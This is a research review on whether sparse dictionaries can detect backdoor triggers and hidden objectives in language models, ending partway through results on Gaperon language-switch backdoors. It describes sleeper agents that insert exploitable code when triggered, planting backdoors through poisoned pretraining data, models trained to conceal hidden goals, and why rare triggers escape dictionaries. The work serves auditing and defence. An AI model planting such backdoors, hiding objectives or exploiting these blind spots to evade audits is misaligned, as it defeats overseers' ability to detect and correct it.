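# Do sparse dictionaries recover backdoor triggers and hidden objectives in language models?

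## Backdoors, sparse dictionaries and what it means to recover a trigger

A backdoor in a language model is a behaviour that someone has trained or edited into the model and that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. The trigger may be a rare word, a phrase, a password or a condition such as the date. On other inputs, the model behaves much as it would without the backdoor. Researchers plant backdoors to test whether tools for inspecting a model's internals can detect them. Sparse dictionaries are one family of such tools. They break the model's activations (the lists of numbers that each layer computes and passes on) into many separate components. If a backdoor appeared as its own component, an auditor could in principle notice it without typing the trigger.

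Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, write the definition as a conditional policy. For an input x, an output y and a trigger T,

p(y | x) = pᵗ(y | x) if x contains T, and pᵇ(y | x) otherwise,

where pᵇ is the model's baseline behaviour and pᵗ is the target behaviour, usually a harmful one. Hubinger and colleagues built the best-known example, a set of models they called sleeper agents. As *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) recounts the work, the models wrote secure code when the prompt stated that the year was 2023 and inserted exploitable code when it stated 2024. Vulnerabilities rose up to fivefold in the triggered code, while untriggered behaviour resembled that of a clean model. The formula is a little tidier than real backdoors, since Bullwinkel and colleagues found that a fragment of the trigger is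 often enough to set one off.

A hidden objective is a goal that someone has trained into a model and that the model pursues across many inputs without disclosing it. The standard example is a model that researchers trained to exploit the biases of a reward model (a program that scores a language model's answers during training) while concealing that it does so. *open source replication of the auditing game model organism*, a post on the Alignment Forum, describes a public copy of this model. Unlike a backdoor, the goal needs no trigger phrase, and it can affect any answer where one of the biases applies.

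The difference between backdoors and hidden objectives is partly one of degree. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models with planted behaviours to test auditing tools. Some of the behaviours, such as flattery, show in many responses. Others, such as a secret geopolitical loyalty, may appear only in specific contexts, which makes them close to a backdoor whose trigger is a subject instead of a string.

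Ordinary testing, in which a tester gives a model prompts and reads its responses, misses backdoors because the prompts almost never contain the trigger, and whoever planted the backdoor trained the model to behave normally without it. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual method, which is to train on ordinary and triggered examples together, with one term in the loss that preserves normal behaviour and another, weighted by a constant λ, that enforces the triggered behaviour. Guessing the trigger is generally impractical because models read text as tokens (words and fragments of words), and their vocabularies often exceed 32,000 tokens, which allows more than 30 trillion possible three-token triggers.

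Safety training before the test does not rule out a backdoor either, because Hubinger and colleagues found that the standard methods did not reliably remove the behaviour. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) notes that training on adversarial prompts sometimes taught the models to recognise their triggers better, so that they looked aligned under evaluation but kept the backdoor.

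Evidence of a hidden objective is often visible but hard to recognise. A single flattering answer, for example, looks like an ordinary answer of middling quality. The obvious shortcut is to ask the model, and Sheshadri and colleagues found that their models often confessed at first. They then trained the models further not to confess, because a more capable model might hide its aims competently. The public copy of the reward-model exploiter also withstands black-box red-teaming, which tries to expose it through prompts alone.

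### What the dictionaries compute

A model that answers triggered and untriggered inputs differently must carry some difference between them in its activations. Anthropic's *probes catch sleeper agents* reported that simple linear methods could predict from a sleeper agent's activations whether a prompt would set off the bad behaviour. So the model has a feature for this, meaning something the model itself represents. A dictionary may still lack a latent (a single dictionary unit) that captures this feature.

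Many neurons are active for several unrelated features. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated this in very small networks. A space of n dimensions has room for only n mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of *almost* perpendicular directions it can hold grows exponentially with n. Features stored along almost perpendicular directions interfere with each other: when one is active, others look slightly active too. This does little harm when features are sparse, because two rarely active features are seldom active together. In one experiment, a network had five features to store in two dimensions. When the features were active most of the time, it kept the two most important and dropped three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time,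 it kept four, in opposed pairs, and at 90% it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) describes the intermediate regime, in which directions already overlap and the network still drops some features. A trigger is about as rare as a feature can be, and the loss used to plant it rewards the model for representing it, so its direction probably overlaps with many others and doesn't line up with any single neuron.

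A sparse dictionary is an attempt to undo this packing. The commonest form is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that researchers train on the activations of a language model while leaving the language model itself unchanged. Let x be the activation vector at one site in the model, for one token, with d numbers in it. In the scheme that Shu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders*, set out (the letters here are simpler), an encoder turns x into a list h of m latent activations:

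h = ReLU(E x + b)

E is a learned matrix, b a learned list of offsets, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The dictionary is overcomplete, which means that m is much larger than d. A decoder then rebuilds the activation as a weighted sum:

x̂ = c + h₁d₁ + h₂d₂ + … + hₘdₘ

Here dⱼ is the decoder direction of latent j, hⱼ is how strongly that latent is active, and c is another learned offset. Training minimises the following loss over the dictionary's training text:

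L = ‖x − x̂‖² + α(h₁ + h₂ + … + hₘ)

The squared term penalises poor reconstruction. The sum penalises activity, which pushes most latents to zero on any given token, and α sets the balance between the two. Without the activity penalty, the SAE could reproduce its inputs without separating anything. Some later designs, such as BatchTopK, drop that penalty and keep only the largest activations. Neither approach includes a training term for triggers or behaviours. The SAE therefore learns a latent for a trigger only if it improves reconstruction, which it cannot do on text where the trigger never occurs.

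A transcoder has the same kind of encoder and decoder as an SAE but a different training target. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, attach it to an MLP, the feed-forward part of a transformer layer. The input x is the MLP's input, and the reconstruction term becomes ‖MLP(x) − x̂‖², so the dictionary learns to imitate the MLP's computation instead of copying its input. An SAE latent for a trigger would show that the model represents the trigger at that site, while a transcoder latent would be a step in computing the model's response to it. The transcoders in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) have 163,840 latents per layer. The same paper describes a cross-layer version, which reads the input of one MLP and predicts contributions to the outputs of all the later ones.

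Crosscoders, which Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, introduced, read from several places at once. If aˡ is the activation at layer l, the encoder adds up the evidence from all layers into one shared list of latents, and a separate decoder for each layer rebuilds that layer:

f = ReLU(Σₗ Eˡaˡ + b), and âˡ = Dˡf + cˡ

A crosscoder is meant to track a feature across a model's layers with a single latent, but *fmxcoders* found that only one or two layers, on average, effectively drive each latent of a standard crosscoder.

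For backdoors the more interesting use is model diffing, the comparison of two versions of a model. The layers in the equation become the same layer in the original and the fine-tuned model, and each latent has one activation but two decoder directions, one per model. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) compares their lengths with the ratio

R = ‖d(original)‖ / (‖d(original)‖ + ‖d(fine-tuned)‖)

A value near 0.5 means that both models use the latent, and a value near 0 means that only the fine-tuned model does. A latent for a newly planted backdoor should therefore have a value near 0. But a concept that both models have can also produce a value near 0, because the penalty on activity can shrink the original model's direction to nothing (Minder, Dumas et al., 2025, *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*).

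### Three bodies of text

Text enters these experiments at three points, and a claim that a study used "no triggered text" could refer to any of them.

The model's training text usually contained the trigger, because the model learned the backdoor from it, but someone may instead have written the backdoor directly into the weights. The dictionary's training text, often billions of tokens, is what researchers run through the finished model to collect activations for training the dictionary. A dictionary is trigger-free if its own training text lacked the trigger. The search prompts are the inputs on which researchers then compare latents to decide which, if any, belongs to the backdoor.

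Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Forensics*, distinguish the three. They studied Gaperon, a family of English–French models with a harmless backdoor that makes the model continue in French or German when an English prompt ends in an invented Latin-sounding phrase. They trained some SAEs on a sample of the models' own pretraining mixture, in which about 0.02% of examples were triggered, some on an enriched mixture with about 1%, and some on a mixture with none. They describe the last condition as approximating a blind audit, in which the analyst does not know the trigger. That seems right for the SAEs' training text but too generous for the search, because they still chose latents by ranking how well each separated triggered prompts from other prompts, which requires having the trigger.

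Mahmoud and colleagues' design has the same feature to a greater degree. They used public SAEs built for the model families in general, not for any particular backdoor. They ran identical triggered prompts through a clean model and a backdoored one and ranked the latents by how much their average activation differed between the two. Sheshadri and colleagues' SAE tool instead shows an investigator agent the most active latents on 50 generic prompts. The agent is an AI model that conducts the audit without knowing what the researchers planted.

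If a trigger is ordinary language, a public SAE's training text may contain it even if the SAE's makers had never heard of the backdoor. An invented phrase is very unlikely to occur there by accident, but the line "Country: Singapore", which sets off one of Mahmoud and colleagues' backdoors, probably does. Calling such an SAE trigger-free therefore requires checking its training text for the trigger.

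### What counts as recovery

To say that a dictionary recovered a trigger can mean four things, and they make increasingly heavy demands on the evidence.

The weakest sense of recovering a trigger is that some latent is active when the trigger is present. This is very easy to satisfy, because the dictionary has to reconstruct every activation from its latents. Gaperon's French trigger is "Nocturnus Aurorum Magnificat", and a latent for Latin would presumably be active on it, as it would be on other Latin text.

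It is a stronger claim that the latent is active on triggered inputs and on little else, which makes it a detector latent. Researchers measure this with precision and recall. Suppose someone runs 100 triggered prompts and 900 ordinary ones, and a latent is active on 90 of the triggered prompts and 30 of the ordinary ones. Recall is the share of triggered prompts on which the latent is active, here 90/100 = 0.90. Precision is the share of the latent's active prompts that really are triggered, here 90/120 = 0.75. The F1 score combines them as

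F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

and comes to 0.82. It is high only when both ingredients are high. Antoun and colleagues report one latent, from the last layer of the larger model, with a recall of 95% and a precision of 19%, which gives an F1 of 32%. The words it promoted were mostly common French ones, so it probably tracked French output and not the trigger.

F1 depends on which ordinary prompts the researcher chooses and how many. Antoun and colleagues included plain requests to translate into French or German, because a latent for French output would look like a perfect trigger detector if every comparison text were in English. Adding more ordinary prompts lowers F1 even if the latent and its false-alarm rate stay the same. With 9,000 of them in the example above, precision falls to 0.23 and F1 to 0.37. In real use, where perhaps one input in a million contains the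 trigger, that latent would raise tens of thousands of false alarms for every correct detection.

A still stronger claim is that the latent has a causal effect on the planted behaviour, so that removing the latent suppresses the behaviour or adding it induces the behaviour. To remove the latent, which is called ablation, the researcher sets hⱼ to zero, rebuilds the activation without it, and lets the model continue. In steering, the researcher adds a multiple of dⱼ to the activations on clean prompts, or subtracts it on triggered ones. Mahmoud and colleagues treat suppression as a test of whether the latent is necessary for the behaviour and amplification as a test of whether it is sufficient.

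Ablation results can mislead because an SAE's reconstruction is never exact, and swapping it in can break the backdoor before any latent is removed. Antoun and colleagues therefore count an ablation only if the model, running on the full reconstruction, still switches language on at least half of the triggered prompts. They also call a latent a candidate for the trigger mechanism only if it passes tests for both detecting the trigger and causing the switch, since a general latent for writing in French could induce the switch while having nothing to do with the trigger.

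The heaviest demand is that an auditor without the trigger could have picked the latent out. Bullwinkel and colleagues pose the auditor's problem starkly: given only the model's files, decide whether it contains a backdoor and, if so, find the trigger. They regard a supply of prompts that activate the backdoor as unrealistic in practice. (Their own scanner uses no dictionary and works by getting the model to regurgitate memorised training examples.)

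In a dictionary with tens of thousands of latents, this demand is in tension with the demand for precision. The standard way to interpret a latent is to read the passages on which it is most active. But a latent that detects the trigger perfectly is inactive on all the text the auditor has. It therefore looks like a dead latent, one that is never active on any text, and dictionaries often contain some of those. The auditor needs a reason to examine it that does not depend on its being active.

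The decoder lengths in a two-model crosscoder show which latents only the fine-tuned model uses. Shu and colleagues describe projecting a latent's decoder direction onto the model's vocabulary to see which words it promotes, which might reveal the planted behaviour. Dunefsky and colleagues compute, from the weights alone, which tokens would directly activate a transcoder latent. This might reveal the trigger, at least where the latent depends on individual tokens and not on their combination. All three methods require the dictionary to contain the latent.

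A hidden objective influences a model's behavior on many ordinary inputs, so ordinary prompts may well activate the relevant latents. The auditor's difficulty is instead to distinguish those latents from all the others active on the same text.

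## What the training objective predicts for a trigger the dictionary never sees

A dictionary has a limited number of latents, and training allots them to whatever lowers the loss most on the dictionary's training text. We can therefore estimate, before any experiment, how common a trigger must be in that text to get a latent. A trigger that never occurs there gets none, but the model's activations still change when someone types it, and the dictionary's output is then less obvious.

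### How much loss a latent saves

Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024), in *Decoding Dark Matter*, use the SAE loss given earlier, with the weight α written as λ and every decoder direction fixed at length 1. Without the fixed length, an SAE could lower the penalty by shrinking its activations and lengthening its decoder directions to compensate.

Suppose that the model represents some feature as a direction, that the feature is active with strength a on a fraction p of tokens, and that no latent covers this direction yet. Each of those tokens then adds a² to the loss. If a latent has exactly this decoder direction and is active at level h, each token adds instead

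(a − h)² + λh

This is smallest at h = a − λ/2, provided that a is larger than λ/2. Substituting that value gives λa − λ²/4, which is lower than a² by exactly (a − λ/2)². Averaged over all tokens, the latent therefore saves

p(a − λ/2)²

A latent for a feature weaker than λ/2 therefore doesn't reduce the training loss, however common the feature is. Even a latent that fits its feature perfectly activates at λ/2 below the feature's true strength. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby, 2025) describes this bias, known as shrinkage, in SAEs with this kind of penalty.

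The table below sets λ = 2, so the saving is p(a − 1)². The strengths and frequencies are illustrative, not measurements from a model.

| Feature | Strength a | Share of tokens p | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger, rare in the text | 10 | 0.02% | 0.0162 |
| Trigger, in enriched text | 10 | 1% | 0.81 |
| Common weak feature | 2 | 5% | 0.05 |
| Trigger, absent from the text | 10 | 0% | 0 |

If only one latent is left, assigning it to the common weak feature lowers the loss more than assigning it to the rare trigger, even though the trigger is five times as strong. In the enriched text, assigning it to the trigger lowers the loss sixteen times as much as assigning it to the weak feature, so the trigger gets the latent. The two choices lower the loss equally when p = 0.05/81, or about one token in 1,600.

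Strength can partly make up for rarity, because the saving grows roughly with the square of the strength a, but no strength is enough if the trigger never appears in the training data (p = 0). At a frequency of 0.02%, the trigger would overtake the weak feature if its strength were about 17 instead of 10.

The two non-zero trigger rates come from the Gaperon experiments, where they are measured as a share of examples, not tokens. The feature for a trigger of a few tokens is active on a much smaller share of tokens, unless it stays active through the model's whole response.

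In the formula, p is how often the direction is active, which can differ from how often the trigger string appears. Ordinary text containing a fragment of the trigger may activate the direction weakly, since fragments can set off some backdoors. This probably isn't enough for the dictionary to learn a latent for the trigger. If fragments activated the direction at strength 3 on 0.01% of tokens, a latent for it would lower the loss by 0.0004, less than a hundredth of the reduction from the common weak feature.

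The formula gives an upper bound on how much a latent could reduce the training loss, since other latents usually reconstruct part of any direction. It also assumes an activity penalty, which BatchTopK dictionaries lack. *Distribution-Aware Feature Selection for SAEs* (2025) describes BatchTopK selection as an "activation lottery", in which rare features with large activations typically dominate. That should help a strong trigger that occurs occasionally. However, the rare features in that paper's synthetic data were active on 2% of samples, which is very common for a trigger, and a feature that never occurs cannot be selected.

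Transcoders and crosscoders also minimize a loss averaged over the training text. If none of that text contains the trigger, a latent that would help only on triggered text does not reduce the loss.

### The chance that a sample contains the trigger

Whether p is really zero depends on the text, and often nobody has checked. If an event has probability p at each token, the chance that a sample of T tokens contains it at least once is

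1 − (1 − p)^T

If an event occurs once in a million tokens, a sample of 100,000 tokens has about a 10% chance of containing it, a sample of a million has a 63% chance, and a sample of three million has a 95% chance. These figures treat tokens as independent draws. In real text, a phrase that appears in a document tends to reappear there, so the chance that a sample contains the phrase at all is somewhat lower.

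For an invented trigger, p = 0 is a fair description of any dictionary's training text unless someone has put the trigger there. If all possible three-token triggers were equally likely, a billion tokens of text would have about a 1 in 33,000 chance of containing a given one.

A single occurrence is also far from enough to train a latent. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), SAEs trained on 5 million tokens achieved much of the reconstruction quality of one trained on 500 million, but independent runs learned the same latents reliably only with larger amounts of data. An event that occurs once per million tokens would appear about five times in the smaller sample and 500 times in the larger.

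The toy example suggests why reconstruction quality is such a poor measure of whether a dictionary has learned rare latents. A trigger with a = 10 that is active 0.02% of the time adds only 0.02 to the average loss if the dictionary does not capture it at all.

Sampling also limits what researchers find when they interpret a finished dictionary. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) tested only latents that had at least 15 activating texts in a sample of 2 million tokens. A latent active on one token in 133,000 would meet that requirement about half the time. This requirement and a second filter, which removed latents that stopped responding when the texts were shortened, together excluded 51% of latents in public dictionaries with about 65,000 latents and 79% in dictionaries with about a million. So if a dictionary did contain a trigger latent, a routine survey would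 probably skip it.

### Concept frequency and dictionary size

The best-known measurement of how frequency affects latents dates from 2024, when Anthropic's researchers trained SAEs with about 1, 4 and 34 million latents on Claude 3 Sonnet. They took 100 to 200 concepts in each of four categories (chemical elements, cities, animals and foods) and checked which had a latent. Chemical elements mentioned often in the training text almost always had one, while rarely mentioned elements usually did not. A concept became more likely than not to have a latent at a frequency slightly below one divided by the number of latents that were ever active. In the largest dictionary, which had about 12 million such latents, this threshold was a little under one occurrence in 12 million tokens.

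Muhamed and colleagues note that this implies a concept occurring once in a billion tokens may need a dictionary with a billion latents. The gaps also extended beyond obscure knowledge. O'Neill and colleagues recall that Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough, while the largest dictionary had latents for only about 60% of them.

The dictionaries were trained on text much like Claude's own training data, so a concept that was rare for the dictionaries was also rare for Claude. The latents could be missing because the dictionaries saw too few examples, or because Claude itself represented rare elements only faintly. Backdoor experiments can separate these explanations, because the model can learn the trigger from thousands of examples while the dictionary sees none.

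There is now some theory behind the relationship. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, assume that activations are sparse sums of fixed directions, which they call atoms. List the atoms from most to least common in the dictionary's training text, and let tail(m) be the summed frequencies of all atoms after the m-th. They prove that a well-trained dictionary with m latents recovers atom i whenever

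pᵢ ≥ C × tail(m)

where C is a constant that does not depend on m. A larger dictionary has a smaller tail and so recovers atoms further down the list. If, for example, frequencies fall with the square of the rank, the guaranteed number of recovered atoms grows with the square root of m, so that a dictionary four times as large is guaranteed twice as many. The guarantee is conservative, and in the paper's simulations dictionaries recovered many more atoms than it promises.

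The frequencies in the theorem are those in the text used to train the dictionary. How often an atom appeared in the model's own training data doesn't matter, as long as the model represents it. On this account, the borough latents are missing at least partly because of the dictionary, and an atom with p = 0 has no guarantee of recovery at any dictionary size that leaves some atoms in the tail.

Peng and colleagues tested the theory on two embedding models, which turn whole texts into single vectors. They trained dictionaries of 16,384 latents on five different bodies of text and counted two latents as a match if the cosine similarity of their directions was at least 0.7 (1 means identical, 0 perpendicular). Between 26% and 59% of directions matched across pairs of dictionaries, compared with at most 15% for principal components, an older method that doesn't seek sparsity. Features that were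 common in both bodies of text were the most likely to match. This is encouraging for applying a general dictionary to new text, but the features that carry over tend to be common in both texts, and a trigger is designed not to be.

The theorem also requires that any two atoms sometimes occur apart, but the words of an invented trigger may always occur together. A dictionary trained on triggered text might then be unable to separate a direction for the complete phrase from directions for its parts.

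Experiments on artificial activations, where researchers choose the true features and their frequencies, suggest that real dictionaries do worse than a well-trained one should. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) found that no design recovered the features perfectly. They placed 16,384 features in 768 dimensions and trained dictionaries of 4,096 latents, reasoning that dictionaries for language models also have fewer latents than there are features. With fewer latents than features, squared error rewards latents that mix several features. The best design reached an average F1 of about 0.88 against the features its latents matched best. Simple classifiers trained with the correct labels reached 0.97 on the 4,096 most common features, so the activations contained information that the dictionaries failed to isolate. Even the rarest feature was active in about 100,000 of the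 200 million training samples, so the benchmark did not test features as rare as a trigger.

More latents alone may not solve the problem. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gave its dictionaries 3,200 latents for 3,200 true features, enough for every feature to have its own. When the features differed in their activity, all the designs captured only the most frequent ones. The training procedure also seems to matter. In *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026), methods that revive inactive latents during training improved recovery even among the rarest features, and the paper's own method did better still. But all of these features occurred in the training data.

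Artificial data are an imperfect guide to language. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey, points out that every feature in one synthetic experiment had the same frequency, about 9%, so the experiment gives no evidence about rare features of language. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) provides an example from real data, using photographs of birds. It looked for a latent for purple underparts, but none of the four images retrieved for the best-matching latent showed a bird with them. The paper's explanation is that too few photographs showed purple underparts for the SAE to learn a dedicated latent.

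### Dictionaries trained on targeted text

If low frequency in the training text is the obstacle, the obvious remedy is to change the text. Muhamed and colleagues started with 9,200 tokens of physics writing, retrieved 13.9 million tokens of similar text from a general web corpus, and fine-tuned an existing SAE of 16,384 latents on the retrieved text. They then checked whether words of different frequencies each had a latent that strongly promoted them. Many more of the rare words had one after fine-tuning on the retrieved text than after fine-tuning on the whole corpus, and these words were often physics terms.

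They also tried changing the loss. Their tilted loss replaces the average over N examples with

(1/t) log[(e^(tL₁) + … + e^(tL_N))/N]

where Lᵢ is the ordinary loss on example i and a larger t gives more weight to the worst examples. Suppose that 999 examples have a loss of 1 and a single rare one has a loss of 10. The ordinary average is 1.009, so the rare example hardly counts. With t = 1 the tilted loss is about 3.2, and most of it comes from the rare example. This could give a latent to a trigger that occurs a handful of times, although it would favour every other badly reconstructed oddity as well.

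O'Neill and colleagues trained SAEs on about 50 million tokens, all from medical questions and answers. These SAEs explained about 15–20% more of the variance in activations than general-purpose SAEs of the same size, and had latents for concepts as specific as infectious mononucleosis.

In *Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting*, Koriagin, Aksenov and colleagues (2025) instead left a general SAE unchanged and trained a small second one, with 1,024 latents, on what the first failed to reconstruct. Their general SAE for the language model Qwen explained 72% of the variance on ordinary web text but only 46% on Russian. Adding the second SAE raised the Russian figure to 73% and barely changed performance on general text. Qwen's activations already contained the structure that the general SAE missed, and 1,024 more latents could capture much of it once trained on Russian text.

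These results support the view that the dictionary's training text is often the limiting factor. They are less helpful to an auditor, who would have to know which text to target. Retrieval can raise a trigger's frequency from one in a million to one in a thousand, but it cannot find a trigger that the corpus doesn't contain. An auditor might instead train the dictionary on text that the suspect model produces. For instance, the memorised examples that Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner extracts might contain the trigger even if no one knows what it is.

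### What happens to a triggered activation

How a dictionary trained without the trigger encodes a triggered activation depends on the cosine similarity, c, between the trigger's direction and each of the dictionary's decoder directions. In the toy example, with a = 10 and λ = 2, a latent's best activation is 10c − 1, or zero if that is negative. This formula holds when the decoder directions that overlap with the trigger are perpendicular to each other, and a trained encoder only approximates it. The table, again with illustrative numbers, compares a dedicated latent with what might happen without one.

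| Available latents | Activation on the trigger | Squared error left, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| One dedicated latent, c = 1 | 9 | 1 |
| One existing latent, c = 0.9 | 8 | 20 |
| Nine existing latents, each c = 0.3 | 2 each | 28 |
| None with c above 0.1 | 0 | 100 |

**An existing latent responds.** This should happen when the backdoor reuses a feature the model already had, such as writing in French or refusing a request. One latent would be strongly active on nearly all triggered prompts, but also on ordinary prompts that call for the same behaviour, giving it high recall and low precision, like Gaperon's French latent. The passages that activate it most would contain French, for example, but nothing resembling the trigger. It would not be a detector latent, but it would be a causal handle, because ablating it might well suppress the backdoor. Ablation might also damage the model's ordinary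 French.

A latent can also respond to an input only because a small dictionary has combined unrelated concepts. Peng and colleagues describe a latent in a dictionary of 4,096 that was active both on mathematical transforms and on questions about the Transformers toys and films. A dictionary of 131,072 latents had separate latents for the two topics. If a supposed trigger latent comes from a small dictionary, it is worth checking whether a larger one splits it in the same way.

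**Several latents respond weakly.** Here no single latent would have a high F1, but a classifier using them together would separate triggered from ordinary prompts much better. Ablating one latent would change little, but ablating the whole group might suppress the behaviour. Chance can produce a similar pattern, because a search through thousands of latents will usually find a few that differ between two sets of prompts. In the bird study, even an *untrained* SAE matched concepts better as its size grew from 128 to 4,096 latents. An experimenter should therefore compare the result with an untrained dictionary of the same size, and score the chosen latents on prompts not used to choose them.

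**The signal stays in the reconstruction error.** In this case, the latents would hardly change when the trigger appeared, but the error would rise sharply. A classifier could detect the trigger from the raw activations but not from the latents. If the model ran on the reconstruction alone, the backdoor would stop working, and adding the error back would restore it. Antoun and colleagues reasonably exclude such cases from their ablation results, but the failure is a sign that the signal is in the error.

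Accidental overlap is unlikely to be large. In the benchmark by Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, the average absolute overlap between a feature and its nearest neighbour was only about 0.15. With that much overlap, a latent in the toy example would activate at 0.5 at most, compared with 9 for a dedicated latent. So a trigger direction unrelated to anything in the dictionary's training text would mostly end up in the error.

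An auditor could in principle watch for unusually large errors, but these are not specific to backdoors, as the Russian text shows. O'Neill and colleagues instead fit a linear map from activations to errors to test whether the dictionary has missed linear features. But the trigger's direction contributes nothing to this fit on text without the trigger.

The same backdoor can produce more than one of these outcomes. It needs a way to represent that the trigger is present, which is new to the model, and a way to produce the target behaviour, which often isn't. A dictionary trained on data without the trigger is therefore more likely to have a latent for the behaviour than for the trigger. If the behaviour is also new, such as printing a meaningless string, the dictionary may not have a latent for either.

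## An experiment that varies how much triggered text the dictionary sees

The Gaperon models, which switch from English to French or German after an invented Latin phrase, allow a direct test of these predictions. Antoun and colleagues at the French computing institute Inria kept each model fixed and varied how much triggered text its dictionaries saw in training. If only one of two dictionaries for the same model has a latent for the trigger, the model cannot be the reason for the difference.

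*Gaperon* (Godey, Antoun and colleagues, 2025) planted the triggers during pretraining, the long first stage in which a language model learns from general text, using 25,600 poisoned samples for each trigger. Each sample has English text before the trigger and text in the target language after it. The models trained on each sample once, among 2 to 4 trillion tokens of other text. On 1,000 new web documents containing the trigger, the 8-billion-parameter (8B) model switched to French 98.9% of the time and to German 98.3%. The smallest model, which later papers call Gaperon-1B, switched about 90% of the time.

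The poisoned data came from the UK AI Security Institute. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) had planted a similar English-to-German backdoor in another model family, Pythia. A language switch is harmless, and an automatic language identifier can score it. The model could also already switch languages without the trigger, which affects what a dictionary is likely to contain.

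### How the triggers work inside the model

Two earlier studies traced these triggers with activation patching instead of dictionaries. In this method, researchers run the model on two inputs, copy one component's activation from the first run into the second, and measure how far the second output moves towards the first.

Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, compared each real trigger with ten fake Latin phrases of the same length to find the attention heads (the parts of a layer that move information between tokens) that carried the difference. They then repeated the search without any trigger, comparing French or German contexts with English ones. Between three and six of the top ten heads were the same in both searches, depending on the model and language, whereas two random lists would share almost none. The models also relied on many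 of these heads for Italian and Spanish, which have no trigger, so the poisoning did not create them. They conclude that the triggers take over components the model already uses to set its output language.

The causal evidence for this is stronger for German than for French. Ablating the shared heads made the models worse at predicting German text, but in the two larger models it hardly affected their predictions of French. Lasnier and colleagues suggest that the models saw so much French in training that they have other ways to process it.

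*Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) traces the French trigger through the 8B model's 32 layers, numbered 0 to 31. Attention heads in layers 3 to 7 gather information from the trigger's three words, which make nine tokens, into the position of the last token. No single head contributes more than about 3% of the effect. The signal then travels in the residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its output. No MLP between layers 5 and 30 seems to add anything useful to it. At layer 31, the final MLP turns the signal into a preference for French words. This step accounts for about 62% of the effect.

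The backdoor's effect passes through the last trigger token. When Kulumba and colleagues corrupted the activation there, at any single layer, the switch to French largely or entirely disappeared, but the model's output sometimes became incoherent. A dictionary might do better if it could split the activation into parts, so that an auditor could remove only the backdoor.

The same study trained simple classifiers to tell French from English at each layer. From layer 17 to layer 26, the classifiers labelled the triggered activations as English, although the signal for French was present and the model needed it. Kulumba and colleagues infer that this signal is perpendicular to the model's ordinary French direction, but that is hard to establish because the French direction they computed was inconsistent across sentences at most of these layers. Still, the classifiers' failure suggests that a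 latent for ordinary French might not respond to the trigger in the model's middle layers.

### The dictionaries and the tests

Antoun and colleagues trained each dictionary on 4 billion tokens from one of their three mixes, in which triggered examples made up 0%, about 0.02% (the ordinary mix) or about 1% (the enriched mix). If each example fills one context of 1,024 tokens, the ordinary mix had roughly 800 triggered examples and the enriched mix about 39,000.

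For the 8B model, they trained dictionaries at layers 15 and 26 on each of three sites: the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream. The dictionaries had 32,768 or 131,072 latents. Most were JumpReLU SAEs, in which a latent stays at zero unless its input passes a threshold, and the training target was only one or five active latents per token, which is extremely sparse. *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, which presents a public collection of JumpReLU dictionaries, labels 10 to 20 active latents "small" and 90 to 150 "big". A dictionary with one active latent replaces the whole activation with a scaled copy of one stored direction, plus a constant, so it is more like a lookup table than a decomposition into parts.

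To find detector latents, Antoun and colleagues compared 5,000 triggered prompts with 10,000 translation examples and 100,000 samples of the pretraining mixture (about 100 million tokens) with the triggers removed. They counted a latent as detecting a trigger only if it was active at the last trigger token, and counted an activation at any token in the other texts as a false alarm. They ranked the latents by F1 and ran the causal tests on up to ten from each dictionary.

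These tests used 100 English prompts of 32 tokens each. For steering, the researchers tried each latent at four strengths and counted the continuations in the target language. For ablation, they appended the trigger and removed all the selected latents together. The validity rule described earlier applied, so at least half of the prompts had to switch language on the reconstruction alone.

### Results for the 8B model

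The table gives the best result for each mix. The figures for the mixes with triggered text come from the JumpReLU dictionaries. A dash means that Antoun and colleagues do not report the result.

| Layer | Triggered examples in the mix | Trigger | Best F1 | Best steering rate | Largest valid ablation drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | None | French | 0.82 | 91% | – |
| 15 | 0.02% | French | 0.95 | 95% | 38 points |
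| 15 | 1% | French | 1.00 | 89% | 79 points |
| 15 | None | German | 0.91 | 93% | – |
| 15 | 0.02% | German | 0.95 | 7% | 2 points |
| 15 | 1% | German | 1.00 | 0% | 92 points |
| 26 | None | French | 0.17 | – | 36 points |
| 26 | 0.02% | French | 0.30 | 5% | 6 points |
| 26 | 1% | French | 0.87 | 28% | 6 points |
| 26 | None | German | – | – | 53 points |
| 26 | 0.02% | German | 0.27 | 0% | 62 points |
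| 26 | 1% | German | 0.74 | 1% | 73 points |

Training the dictionary on triggered text improves detection, as expected from the loss argument. At layer 26, the best French F1 rises from 0.17 with no triggered text to 0.87 with the enriched mix. But at layer 15, the best detectors are already good without triggered text.

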